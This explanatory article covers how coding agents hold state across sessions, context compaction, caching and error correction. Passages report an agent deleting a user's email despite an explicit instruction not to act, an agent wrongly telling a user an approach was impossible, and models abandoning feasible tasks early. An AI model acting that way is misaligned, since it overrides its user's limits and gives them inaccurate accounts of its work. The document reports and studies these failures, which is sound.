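# How coding agents keep state, correct errors and stay continuous across sessions

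## What a coding agent is and which parts of it last

A coding agent is a computer program that writes and changes other programs. It is built around a large language model, which has learned from a large amount of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Ordinary software around the model opens and edits files, runs commands and passes the results back to the model, repeating these steps until the task is complete. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot all work this way. A programmer can give one of them a bug report and leave it to repair the program unattended.

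Agents now write a large part of the world's new software. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, cited Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, which says that Claude, the company's model, wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September 2026. The prospectus doesn't define "contribution", but Claude's share has clearly grown. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the code added to the company's codebase at above 80% in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports a similar shift on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. More than 40% of September's pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a project) began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March.

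The volume of code is a poorer guide. According to the prospectus, the average Anthropic engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic had earlier put the second-quarter figure at eight times. Either output per engineer grew more than fivefold in three months or the two figures count different things. Anthropic also concedes that lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

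The model keeps no record of what it has done, so anything a coding agent retains from one hour or week to the next is stored outside the model.

### The model and the harness

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. From a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence, and repeats the process. The computation uses a very large set of numbers called weights, which the developer sets during training. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can process in one call, and anything the model needs to take into account must fit inside it.

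A coding agent is a model combined with a harness. The model only produces text. The harness is the ordinary software that builds the model's input, acts on its output and controls when to call it again. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes in the harness the tools, the sandboxes (sealed-off places to run code), the memory, the permission limits and the loop that connects them. In Anthropic's product, Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness.

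The model acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a command or to read or edit a file. The model writes each request as text in a fixed format, the harness carries it out, and the result goes into the model's next input. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a request to fix failing tests. The agent may run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read those, edit them, and run the tests again. It chooses which files to search for based on the error output, rather than following a script. A session is one continuous run of this kind, from the first input until the agent's context is gone, and a long one can contain hundreds of calls to the model.

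### Why each call starts from nothing

Write θ for the weights and x₁ for the text of the first call. The model's output, y₁, comes from a probability distribution that depends on θ and x₁ and on nothing else. If y₁ contains a tool call, the harness runs it, obtains a result r₁, and makes the second call with a longer text:

x₂ = x₁ + y₁ + r₁

Here the plus sign means placing one text after another. The third input is x₂ + y₂ + r₂, and so on. The text changes with each input, but the weights stay the same.

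Engineers call such a model stateless. If the harness left the error message r₁ out of x₂, the model would have no trace of the failed test and would continue as though no one had run it. The model appears to remember earlier steps in a session because the harness sends the accumulated text again at every step. Providers do store intermediate results for text that recurs from call to call, but this only speeds up the processing of text the harness supplies anyway.

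The model does nothing between calls, so it cannot detect that a file it read earlier has changed. Claude Code therefore adds a note to the conversation when that happens, according to Anthropic's glossary for the product.

When a session ends, the next one begins without the conversation. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) calls this the episodic design. The agent takes a task, works on it, delivers a result and resets, losing its observations and its record of the approaches it abandoned. The paper says designers like this because a reset that keeps nothing also removes any poisoned instruction or mistaken belief, and because they can judge the agent's safety one episode at a time.

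### The project the agent works on

Coding agents keep track of long projects with tools that programmers were already using. A repository is a project's folder of files and the record of how they have changed, which is usually kept with Git. Each entry in the record is a commit, a saved snapshot of the project with a short message about what changed. A branch is a separate line of commits, which lets someone try an idea without changing the main version. A worktree is a separate working copy attached to the same repository, usually with its own branch, so that two agents can edit the project at once without overwriting each other's files.

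A test suite is a collection of small programs that run parts of the project and compare the actual output with the expected output. Its main use over time is to catch regressions, which are changes that break behaviour that used to work. For example, a repair to the login page might stop password resets from working. A test that tries a password reset would then fail and reveal the problem. Without that test, a customer may be the first to notice.

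These records also serve as the agent's memory. Fu and colleagues point out that the program itself stores progress, since each edit leaves it in a new state that later steps can inspect and run. They also highlight the regression tests and small tools that agents write as they work. A test that an agent writes in one session can catch a mistake in a later session that has no record of the earlier conversation.

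### Where state can sit

Persistent state is anything that outlasts a session and can change what a later session does. Most of the places in the table below can hold it. The context cannot, and it is unclear whether running processes can.

| Place | How long it lasts | Who can write to it | What erases it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: the numbers set in training | Across all sessions, for as long as the provider keeps the model in service | The developer, through training; an ordinary session changes nothing | Deletion by the developer; for a user, the model's withdrawal or a switch to another one |
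| Context: the text of the current session | One session at most, and often less for its oldest parts | The user, the model, the harness, and any tool whose output enters the text | Compaction, a command to clear it, or the end of the session |
| Running processes: an open shell, a test server, data in working memory | Until the process stops, which may be after the session ends | The agent through commands, the user, and the process itself | A crash, a stop command, or a restart of the machine |
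| Files: source code, settings, context files, saved transcripts | Until someone changes them, or until a temporary machine shuts down for good | The agent, the user, and any program with permission | Overwriting, deletion, or loss of the disk |
| Version history: commits and branches | As long as a copy of the repository exists and a branch or other label leads to the commit | Anyone with the right to commit, agents included | Rewriting the history or deleting a branch, followed by Git's clean-up; loss of every copy |
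| Outside memory stores: notes or databases kept apart from the repository | Until deletion or an expiry date | The agent, the harness, users, and sometimes other agents | Deletion, overwriting, expiry rules, or loss of access |

Compaction replaces the earlier part of a session's text with a summary so that the session can continue. A context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, is loaded by the harness at the start of every session in a repository, and people use it for standing instructions about the project. Claude Code also saves each session's conversation to a transcript file on disk. When a user reopens an old session, the harness reads that file and gives the model the old text again.

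It is easy to put something in the wrong row. An agent on a laptop might edit nine files, commit and upload six of them, and save some notes about the project in its memory folder. A colleague then starts a cloud session on the same project. According to Anthropic, cloud sessions start from a fresh copy of the repository and do not read the memory folder on the user's machine, so the new session has the new versions of the six uploaded files, the old versions of the other three, and none of the notes. Two agents in separate worktrees on one laptop each have their own files but share a memory folder.

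Some of an agent's actions have lasting effects that the table does not cover. Claude Code copies a file before editing it so the user can restore the earlier version. Anthropic warns that these checkpoints do not extend to remote systems. If the agent has altered a live database or put a new version of a website online, rewinding the session does not undo those changes. Ding and colleagues include such changes in what a persistent agent is responsible for, along with permissions, passwords and lists of unfinished tasks, though most people would not call any of these memory.

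They also argue convincingly that state isn't better just because it lasts longer. A stored password can keep granting access after its owner meant it to lapse. A summary from months ago can override newer evidence because the search software ranks it higher. In the 435 works they surveyed, they found far more effort on storing and retrieving state than on correcting or discarding it.

### Two charges against such systems

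One objection is that errors must accumulate because nothing corrects them. A model produces its output one token at a time, each based on the text so far, so an early mistake affects everything after it. The neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun popularized the calculation behind this objection. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single error is fatal, it completes a run of 100 steps about 37% of the time and a run of 500 steps less than 1% of the time. Persistent state could make things worse, since a mistake in a file or a note becomes input to the next session, which may build on it. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that no later step repairs an earlier one.

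The other charge is that nothing in such a system maintains itself. A living cell builds its own membrane and replaces its worn-out proteins, and one theory of living systems holds that this continual self-production is what makes a thing alive. A coding agent does nothing comparable for itself. Engineers trained the model, a company pays for the electricity and replaces the broken machines, and a programmer decides whether the agent should run at all. On a modest reading of the charge, the agent does not look after its own equipment: its notes go stale, its tools stop working after an update, and it carries on until a person steps in. On a strong reading, even an agent with perfectly kept notes would be missing something, because its existence never depends on anything it does.

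### Three loops

Both charges are about missing feedback, where the result of an action doesn't affect the next one. But a system can get feedback about some things and not others.

In the task loop, the agent uses feedback to correct the program it is working on. Suppose an agent changes the function that calculates shipping costs and runs the test suite. One test now fails because parcels over 20 kilos come out as free. The agent reads the failure, edits the function again, and repeats until the test passes. Anthropic calls this a verification loop and warns that without a check the agent can run, only the agent decides when the work is finished.

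The upkeep loop is feedback by which the agent corrects its own notes, tools or harness. For example, suppose a programmer tells the agent that it used the wrong program to install the project's packages. The agent writes this down, and a new session the following week loads the note and uses the right program. Claude Code's automatic memory works similarly, though only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its index load at the start of a session. Without an upkeep loop, an agent could fix every bug it met and still start each session with the same wrong guess. People often remain part of the loop. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, described automated Copilot routines that learn from their results and propose changes, which developers approve or reject.

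The survival loop is feedback by which a system maintains the conditions it needs to keep existing. A bacterium, for example, senses that sugar is getting more concentrated in one direction and keeps swimming that way. It uses the sugar to power and rebuild the parts that sense and swim, and it dies if it swims the wrong way for long enough. By contrast, a failed test run leaves a coding agent's weights and harness unchanged.

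## How state builds up during a session, and what is lost when the context fills

During a session, a coding agent's working state is split between the context and the project on disk. As the agent changes files, the text the model read about them earlier stays in the context and becomes outdated. The context also grows with every step, so the harness eventually has to shorten it.

### The loop, written out

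As before, xₜ is the text of call t, yₜ the model's output and rₜ the result of the tool call. Write eₜ for the state of the environment, meaning the files, the running processes and anything else a command can touch. Each step then has three parts:

yₜ ~ p(y | xₜ, θ)

(eₜ₊₁, rₜ) = T(eₜ, yₜ)

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + yₜ + rₜ

In the new middle line, T stands for whatever the computer does with the model's command. This may change the environment, and it returns an observation. The harness still appends both the action and the observation to the context.

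The model has only accumulated observations, not eₜ itself. Each observation covers a small part of the environment as it was at one moment, and the environment can change without any action from the agent, for instance when a programmer edits a file in another window.

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the full program as two nested loops. The outer loop waits for a message from the user. The inner loop calls the model and runs its tool calls until a reply contains no tool call, then shows that reply to the user. Before each call to the model, the harness checks whether the text still fits in the context window and shortens it if it doesn't. Codex, Claude Code, OpenCode, Goose and Google's Gemini CLI share this design.

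### One bug fix in six tool calls

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of €50 or more, and a customer who spent exactly €50 had to pay €4.95. A programmer passes the complaint to a coding agent. The context starts at 9,000 tokens, made up of the harness's instructions, the descriptions of the tools and the complaint. (The token counts are invented.)

| Tool call | What it adds to the context | Context afterwards | What changes on disk |
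|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search the project for "delivery" | The names `delivery.py` and `test_delivery.py` | 9,200 | Nothing |
| 2. Read both files | Their full text, including the line `if total > 50` | 11,200 | Nothing |
| 3. Add a test for an order of exactly €50 | The new test and a confirmation | 11,500 | `test_delivery.py` gains a test |
| 4. Run the tests | One failure: expected 0, got 4.95 | 12,300 | No source file changes |
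| 5. Replace `>` with `>=` in `delivery.py` | The edit and a confirmation | 12,500 | `delivery.py` has the new comparison |
| 6. Run the tests again | A report that all tests pass | 13,000 | No source file changes |

After six calls, the project differs from its starting state by one test and one character. The context is 4,000 tokens longer, and part of it is out of date because the copy of `delivery.py` from call 2 still has the old comparison. The model has to combine that copy with the edit from call 5 to work out what the file now contains.

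If the session ended here, the repair and the new test would remain, but the failed run in call 4 and any reasoning about why the comparison was wrong would be lost with the context. While the session lasts, failed attempts stay in the context, where they can make further mistakes more likely.

### When the context and the files disagree

Now suppose the programmer opens `delivery.py` between calls 2 and 5 and renames `total` to `order_total`. The context still has the old name. If the agent's editing tool works by replacing an exact passage of text, the edit in call 5 fails because that passage is no longer in the file. The failure is useful because the error message enters the context and leads the agent to read the file again, which adds the current text to the end of the context. The old copy remains earlier in the context, so the model has to use the later one.

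A mismatch is worse when it causes no error. If the programmer had instead moved the €50 limit into a settings file, the edit might succeed but have no effect, and the agent would find out only by running the test. Claude Code's notes about changed files help because they give the model a reason to reread before editing.

A shell, the program that runs typed commands, can cause the same trouble. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's agent Codex, whose default shell tool starts a new process for each command. If the agent runs `cd frontend` to move into a folder, the move applies only to that process, which ends a moment later. The next command starts in the original folder, although the context shows a move that apparently worked. The tool therefore lets the model specify the working folder with each command. An agent that has lost track can run `pwd`, which prints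 the current folder.

### What a long session costs

Since the harness sends the whole context every time, the model reads the early parts over and over. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens, and leave out the instructions at the start. The first call reads 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000, and so on, so 50 calls read

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,000 × 1,275 = 2,550,000 tokens.

The final context holds only 100,000 tokens, so the model has processed each one about 25 times on average. If each of n steps adds d tokens, the model processes d × n(n + 1)/2 tokens in total, which grows with the square of the number of steps. In a session of 100 steps, it would process 10.1 million tokens, about four times as many.

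Prefix caching removes most of the repeated work. When a model processes a token, the computation depends only on that token and the ones before it. If a new input begins with exactly the same text as the previous one, the provider can reuse the stored intermediate results for that part and start computing at the first new token. In the example, the provider would compute 100,000 tokens and take the other 2.45 million from the cache. According to Bolin, the computation needed to run the model then grows in proportion to the length of the session, though the amount of text Codex sends over the network still grows with the square of that length.

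The cache can be reused only up to the first token that differs from the earlier prompt. Changing the list of tools or switching models mid-session alters text near the beginning, so everything after it has to be processed again. A bug in Codex once caused cache misses by listing some tools in an inconsistent order. To preserve the cache when the working folder changes, Codex appends a message with the new folder instead of editing the old one. Outdated statements stay in the context partly because removing them would mean reprocessing everything that follows.

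The cache also expires. According to *Prompt Caching in Codex CLI* (2026), a prompt must be at least 1,024 tokens long to be cached, and the cache expires after five to ten idle minutes, with an upper limit of an hour, or up to 24 hours for some models. A programmer who returns to a session after a long break may therefore pay for the whole text again.

A long context adds cost even when it is cached, because the model still has to take all the earlier tokens into account whenever it generates a new one. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues measured this in *You don't need long context* (2026), using rented hardware and input that had already been processed. Serving three open models with windows of 256,000 tokens cost 3.6 to 7 times as much per generated token as with windows of 16,000.

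### Truncation, compaction and resets

Context windows range from 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 to about a million for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Harnesses usually intervene before the window is full, partly because models reason less well over long inputs, a problem engineers call context rot, and partly because the model needs free space to write a summary.

**Truncation** deletes text by a fixed rule, such as removing the oldest messages or the output of old tool calls. The remaining text stays word for word, and the harness doesn't need to call the model. But if the rule removes the oldest messages first, the user's request can disappear from the context.

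The effect of hiding old tool output varies a lot between harnesses. *MemTrace* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested it on SWE-EVO, a set of tasks taken from the release histories of Python projects. Compared with each harness's default method, hiding the output raised the share of solved tasks by 17.4 percentage points in Codex and lowered it by 28.3 points in mini-swe-agent, with the same model in both.

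**Compaction** asks a model to write a summary. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding model, gives the procedure in detail:

1. Before each call, the harness counts the tokens and begins compaction if they have reached a set share of the window.
2. It reserves a fifth of the window for the summary, plus room for the instruction to summarize, and deletes the oldest complete exchanges until the rest fits.
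3. The model summarizes what is left.
4. The harness builds a new context from the system instructions, the original task, a line announcing the summary, and the summary itself.

With a 200,000-token window, a 90% trigger and a 1,000-token instruction, summarization starts when the conversation reaches 180,000 tokens, but only 159,000 fit in the request. The oldest 21,000 or so are dropped before the model starts writing the summary. The original task survives because step 4 copies it in separately.

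Codex used to replace the conversation with a readable summary. It now calls a service that returns a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted, so a user can't inspect everything the compaction kept.

Harnesses usually store the full transcript too, so they could in principle write a fresh summary from it for every call. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that summarizing 800,000 tokens of history into 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes for the writing alone. Agents therefore carry the summary forward, and the next compaction summarizes a text that already contains the previous summary. A detail left out of the earlier summary doesn't come back unless the agent finds it again in a file or transcript.

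In a **context reset**, the agent writes a handover file, the harness discards the whole conversation, and a new session starts from the instructions and that file. The agent then has to reread the relevant parts of the project.

| Method | What the next call contains | What the model no longer has | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Selected text, word for word | Everything the rule removed | Almost none |
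| Compaction | Instructions, usually a summary, and often the original task or recent messages | Exact wording and anything the summary omitted | One long call to the model |
| Reset | Instructions and a handover file | The whole conversation | Writing the handover and reading the project again |

All three also invalidate the cached prefix from the first change onward, so the next call costs more per token than usual.

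### What a summary leaves out

*KVMem* (2026), a paper on storing agents' working text, notes that two different histories can produce the same summary. If a later question depends on the difference between them, no model can answer it from the summary. Belcak and colleagues imagine an agent that tosses coins with a tool and may later have to report any one of the results. With enough tosses, a fixed-length summary cannot preserve every result.

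In other cases the summary has plenty of room, and the difficulty is knowing what to keep. Tirmazi and colleagues consider an agent that has listed the outside packages a project uses. After a compaction, someone gives it a list of packages with known security flaws and asks whether the project uses any. Because the summary was written before the question, it must contain enough information to reconstruct the project's list exactly. For N packages out of U possible ones, that takes at least N × log₂(U/N) bits. For 1,000 packages out of a million, this is about 10,000 bits, or little more than a kilobyte. Almost any summary could hold that much, provided the model predicted that the list would be needed.

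Telling a compaction service what will be needed later doesn't always help. The same team put 15,000 items into the context of Anthropic's service and stated that the only later questions would be whether a given item was on the list. The answers were close to random guessing. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for checking whether an item is in a set, did much better in the same space. The test is harsh, since a programmer would keep such a list in a file, but it suggests that summaries are poorly suited to storing long lists of exact values.

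Much of what a coding agent forgets is still on disk, but the agent has to look for it. *CliffCompaction* (2026) points out that when a summary is mostly right, the model carries on as if it had all the information and doesn't reopen the files or documentation, so small errors in the summary go unnoticed and add up. The paper's method keeps short excerpts word for word, drops the bulky material, and discards the previous compaction each time it makes a new one. Old information disappears from the context completely, but the model gets no reworded version of it to trust.

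Compaction does little harm to benchmark scores. Belcak and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol six sets of multi-step tasks and capped the context at limits from 8,000 to 48,000 tokens. Compared with runs that kept the full history, Opus 4.5's scores changed by −3.7 to +5.6 percentage points, and GPT 5.6 Sol's by −3.3 to +4.4.

They then compacted after every action, so each call began with only the task and a short written description of the current state. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from public software projects, Opus 4.5 solved 70.0% with the full history and 70.2% with this compaction. GPT 5.6 Sol fell from 84.4% to 82.4%.

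This is good evidence that a model can finish a well-defined repair from short notes. But the repairs are mostly small. With the full history, the median GPT 5.6 Sol run on SWE-bench Verified peaked at only 18,000 tokens of context. The harness also supplied the complete task again after each compaction, and success meant passing hidden tests. An agent that abandoned a good plan would still count as successful if its second plan passed them.

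*Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) looks directly at plans in a single session. A user wanted to copy text from a terminal program without stray line breaks and spaces. The agent, running the open model Qwen3.8-27B, found that it could intercept the program's own copy function and decided to do so. The context was compacted before the agent had written that code. Afterward, the agent built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible.

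Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from just before that compaction. The agent kept to its chosen approach in all 15 runs without compaction and in 13 of 35 runs with the harness's default summary. Their own method, which keeps all the user's messages and the agent's visible prose word for word, raised this to 24 of 35.

Using a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Terra, didn't help when it took over the same session with the default summary. It kept to the approach in none of 20 runs. All 20 summaries described the investigation as finished, with no way found to intercept the copy function. With a version of Woolford and Suzuki's method, Terra kept to the approach in 14 of 20 runs.

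The rates are weak evidence about sessions in general, because the researchers picked this one after compaction had derailed it. The agent had also stated its decision only in its reasoning, the working text a model writes before it answers or acts, and the default summarizer doesn't receive that text. A harness could fix this fault by passing the reasoning to the summarizer, or by having the agent write down each decision outside its reasoning as it makes it.

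### A documented case of a lost instruction

Losing a prohibition can do more damage than losing a plan, which wastes time. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". OpenClaw started deleting email anyway. It is a personal assistant rather than a coding agent, but it also compacts long sessions. Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same workflow had run well for weeks in a test inbox.

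Yue said that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the compaction lost the instruction. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this explanation on his weblog, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also attributes it to Yue. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Yue sent several messages telling the agent to stop while it was still deleting, and the earlier compaction can't have removed those.

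*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation with an open model, gpt-oss-120b. In each of 100 sessions, the user asked for suggestions and told the agent not to act yet. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, the user sent a short message such as "continue", and the agent deleted email in 30 sessions. The summary had dropped the instruction in 28 of those 30. Repeating the instruction straight after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so the agent sometimes deleted email even with the instruction in its context.

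The researchers also inserted standing instructions into conversations of about 100,000 tokens and checked which ones remained after the conversations were shortened. On average, the summaries and other shortened texts kept 17% of the instructions. Of 126 instructions that occurred naturally in coding tasks, the best method kept 28.6%.

Those averages probably understate how much the best current products retain. Most of the tests used small open models, and two of the methods didn't use a summary at all. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the conversation and the prompt. Retention also depended on length, reaching about 90% in one set of conversations when there were only 10,000 tokens to compress.

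Their remedy is to keep standing instructions in a list separate from the summary. A small model reads each user message and copies any standing instruction to the list, which the harness attaches to the compacted context. With this method, more than 90% of the inserted instructions survived, and the model followed them at least 93% of the time in multiple-choice tests.

### Stopping early near the limit

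Anthropic reported in 2026 that some models start wrapping up unfinished work as they approach what they take to be their context limit. Engineers call this pattern in the output "context anxiety", without implying anything about feelings.

Anthropic's engineers found that compaction didn't reliably stop this behavior, because the same session continues on a shortened history. A reset did, because it gives the model a clean start. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the behavior so strongly that the engineers built resets into their harness for long projects, although this used more tokens and added delay and complexity. The behavior had largely gone with Opus 4.5, so they dropped the resets and let each agent run as one continuous session with automatic compaction. Other parts of the harness changed at the same time, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but it does mean that a harness can contain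 workarounds for problems that newer models no longer have.

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) reports the first systematic measurement of context anxiety. The researchers gave models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks must be moved between pegs. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so twelve disks take 4,095, which fits comfortably within the models' limits. The researchers counted a failure as context anxiety if the model gave up on the grounds that the solution would be too long. Such failures made up 73.4% of the total for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66.3% for DeepSeek R1, but only 10.7% for Sonnet 4.5 and 5.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

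The low figure for Sonnet 4.5 doesn't contradict Anthropic's account, because answering a puzzle in one go is very different from coding for hours with a nearly full context. Igbinedion and colleagues attribute context anxiety to bad estimates of token use. Models overestimated the tokens they had used by about 24% in responses that showed context anxiety, and underestimated them by 19% in the others. But the researchers asked for these estimates only after the model had answered, so giving up may have caused the wrong estimates rather than the reverse. Further training on correct solutions that showed no context anxiety cut the behaviour by more than half, which suggests that much of it is learned.

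### Checking old evidence against the current files

An agent can also go wrong by accurately recalling an observation that is out of date. In the delivery example, the failure in call 4 no longer held at call 5. If the agent looked up only that failure after a later compaction, it would search for a bug it had already fixed. Xu and colleagues designed MemTrace to prevent this.

MemTrace turns each completed piece of work, such as an edit, a diagnosis or a test result, into a permanent record. The record includes the state of the repository at the time and the files, functions and tests involved. Links between records show, for example, that a repair depends on a diagnosis or that a later edit replaces an earlier one. A separate map shows how the current files, functions and tests relate to each other. When the context fills up, the full records move to storage and short references to them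 stay in the context.

After the context has been cut, MemTrace looks for records that bear on the next action. It restores a record τ only if

applies(τ) = aligned(τ, R) and not superseded(τ, m),

where R is the current repository and m the current progress of the task. "Aligned" means that the conditions under which the record was true still hold. For a test result, that covers the test itself and the code it depended on, so an unchanged target function isn't enough. "Superseded" requires an explicit link to a replacement, because an old record may still be correct. If a record fails the check, the agent reads the current file or runs the test again.

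The failure from call 4 would not meet the first condition because `delivery.py` has changed. A link to the passing run in call 6 could also rule it out under the second condition.

Records go out of date often enough to make this worthwhile. For 57% of the 9,226 records tied to particular files, at least one of those files later changed. A change doesn't always make the record wrong, but the agent can no longer trust the record without checking it.

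Xu and colleagues tested the system in Codex with a DeepSeek model, against the harness's default method and other ways of managing context:

| Benchmark | Codex default | Best alternative to MemTrace | MemTrace | Gain over best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE: 113 long engineering tasks, share solved | 35.4% | 35.4% | 56.6% | 21.2 points |
| SWE-EVO: 46 software-update tasks, share solved | 47.8% | 65.2% | 69.6% | 4.4 points |
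| SWE-Milestone: 98 stages of ongoing projects, combined score | 28.6% | 28.6% | 46.4% | 17.8 points |

The gain on DeepSWE is substantial, with 64 tasks solved against 40. The gain on SWE-EVO is two tasks and could easily be chance, although it was 10.8 points when the agent was mini-swe-agent. All the results come from one model with a 200,000-token window, and a stronger model might benefit less.

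Storing records alone didn't improve the agent's results on DeepSWE. With the records but without the links or the map of the code, it solved 32.1% of tasks, slightly below the Codex default. Adding the links raised this to 44.2%, and adding the map as well raised it to the full 56.6%. None of these variants removed only the check against the current files, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from that check and how much from finding the right records.

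The extra bookkeeping can slow an agent down. In Codex, MemTrace raised the average time per task from 42 to 54 minutes on DeepSWE and from 30 to 82 minutes on SWE-EVO. In mini-swe-agent, it cut the default's average from 104 to 75 minutes on DeepSWE and from 171 to 114 minutes on SWE-EVO.

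## How test results correct errors, and when correction fails

The claim that errors must accumulate rests on LeCun's calculation, which doesn't account for repairs. The result changes substantially if an agent can repair some of its mistakes, and it depends heavily on the share repaired in time.

### What repair does to the calculation

LeCun (2024), in slides for a talk at Harvard, considered the probability e that any one token takes an answer outside the set of correct answers. For an agent whose steps each succeed with probability p = 1 − e, the chance of completing t steps without an error is pᵗ. Setting this to one half gives the length of task that the agent completes half the time:

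t = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

For an error rate of 1%, the answer is 69 steps.

Now suppose the agent catches and repairs a share r of its errors. The effective error rate falls from e to e(1 − r), and the length becomes

t = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − e(1 − r)) ≈ 0.693 / (e(1 − r))

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.9, the agent now has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 693 steps. Repairing half the errors only doubles the original length, to 138 steps, while repairing 99% raises it to about 6,900. LeCun's conclusion still holds in a weaker form, because for any r below 1 the chance of success falls towards zero as tasks get longer.

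The formula still assumes that errors are independent, that the error rate stays constant, and that repairs take no extra steps and never break anything. These assumptions mostly make the agent look more reliable than it is. The formula also assumes that every unrepaired error is fatal, which is too pessimistic because many mistakes in a program do no harm. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and argues that the open question is whether real systems with a checker produce independent, unrecoverable errors.

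A check can also do damage by rejecting correct work. Let f be the probability that it rejects a correct step, and d the probability that the agent then breaks something while "repairing" it. The error rate becomes

e(1 − r) + (1 − e) × f × d

If f is 5% and d is 10% (both invented figures), the 693 steps shrink to about 116.

*ExecCritic* (2026) reports a loss of this kind. One agent wrote tests and another repaired the program, using problems from SWE-bench Verified. The repair agent solved 61.2% of the problems without tests from its partner. Tests from an untrained Qwen model lowered that to 57.3%, while tests from GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 65.3%. This comparison does not count the tests that pass wrong code.

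An error is repaired only if it produces a visible signal, the agent acts on that signal in time, and the fix works. If v, a and s are the probabilities of these events, each given the ones before, then the probability of repair is r = v × a × s. Even at 90% each, r is only 0.73, and the formula then gives about 255 steps.

### When earlier errors cause new ones

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

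Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. Even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors dropped below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have dropped that low until turn 69.

Either the growing length of the text or the errors in it could have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were close to perfect when the history was fully correct, but their accuracy dropped steadily as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text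 will tend to continue a text full of mistakes with another mistake.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering. They were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the history contained, even if every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewards correct results instead of likely text. Their reasoning also didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

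Asking a model to work step by step or to check its previous total did not have the same benefit. Gemma models improved at first but filled their context windows sooner, while Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Removing old turns from the context helped with a running sum, which needs only the latest total, but a programming task usually needs more of its history.

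Today's leading coding agents use models that reason before they act, so self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem for them than these experiments with ordinary models suggest. The running-sum task also gave the model no feedback, whereas a coding agent would often see an error message and could act on it.

A model can become more likely to repeat a failed tool call even after seeing the error message. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured how likely small models were to write a particular call before trying it, and again with the failed attempt in the context. The call became more likely in at least 90% of cases. About 83% of the increase came from the text of the call itself, which the model tends to copy regardless of what the tool reported.

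Deleting a failed call restores the exact context that led to it, so a model running without randomness will write the same call again. The paper recommends that the harness keep the diagnosis but leave out the wording of the failed call. For example, the harness could report that a file doesn't exist without repeating the command that looked for it.

### What an outside check adds

Researchers built early versions of the correction loop in 2023. In Self-Debugging, a model explained its own program in words, then used the explanation and any test results to revise the code. In Reflexion, a model wrote a short comment on a failed attempt and read it before the next one. Both methods added useful text to the model's context without changing its weights.

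The same year, Huang, Chen and colleagues tested models on reasoning problems without outside feedback. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* reports that asking a model to review its answer didn't reliably improve the answer and sometimes made it worse. Some earlier successes at self-correction had depended on using the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising. A coding agent doesn't have the correct answer, but it can run the program and get information that wasn't already in its context.

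Newer models still have trouble judging work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested several as reviewers. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77.0% of the wrong work it reviewed and rejected 7.8% of the correct work. GPT-6.1 was stricter, accepting 41.6% of the wrong work and rejecting 57.1% of the correct work, which is barely better than deciding at random.

Fu and colleagues describe kinds of feedback other than test results. A compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, catches structural mistakes before the program starts. A fuzzer, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, can find an exact input that crashes it. The agent can then rerun the program on that input after each attempted fix.

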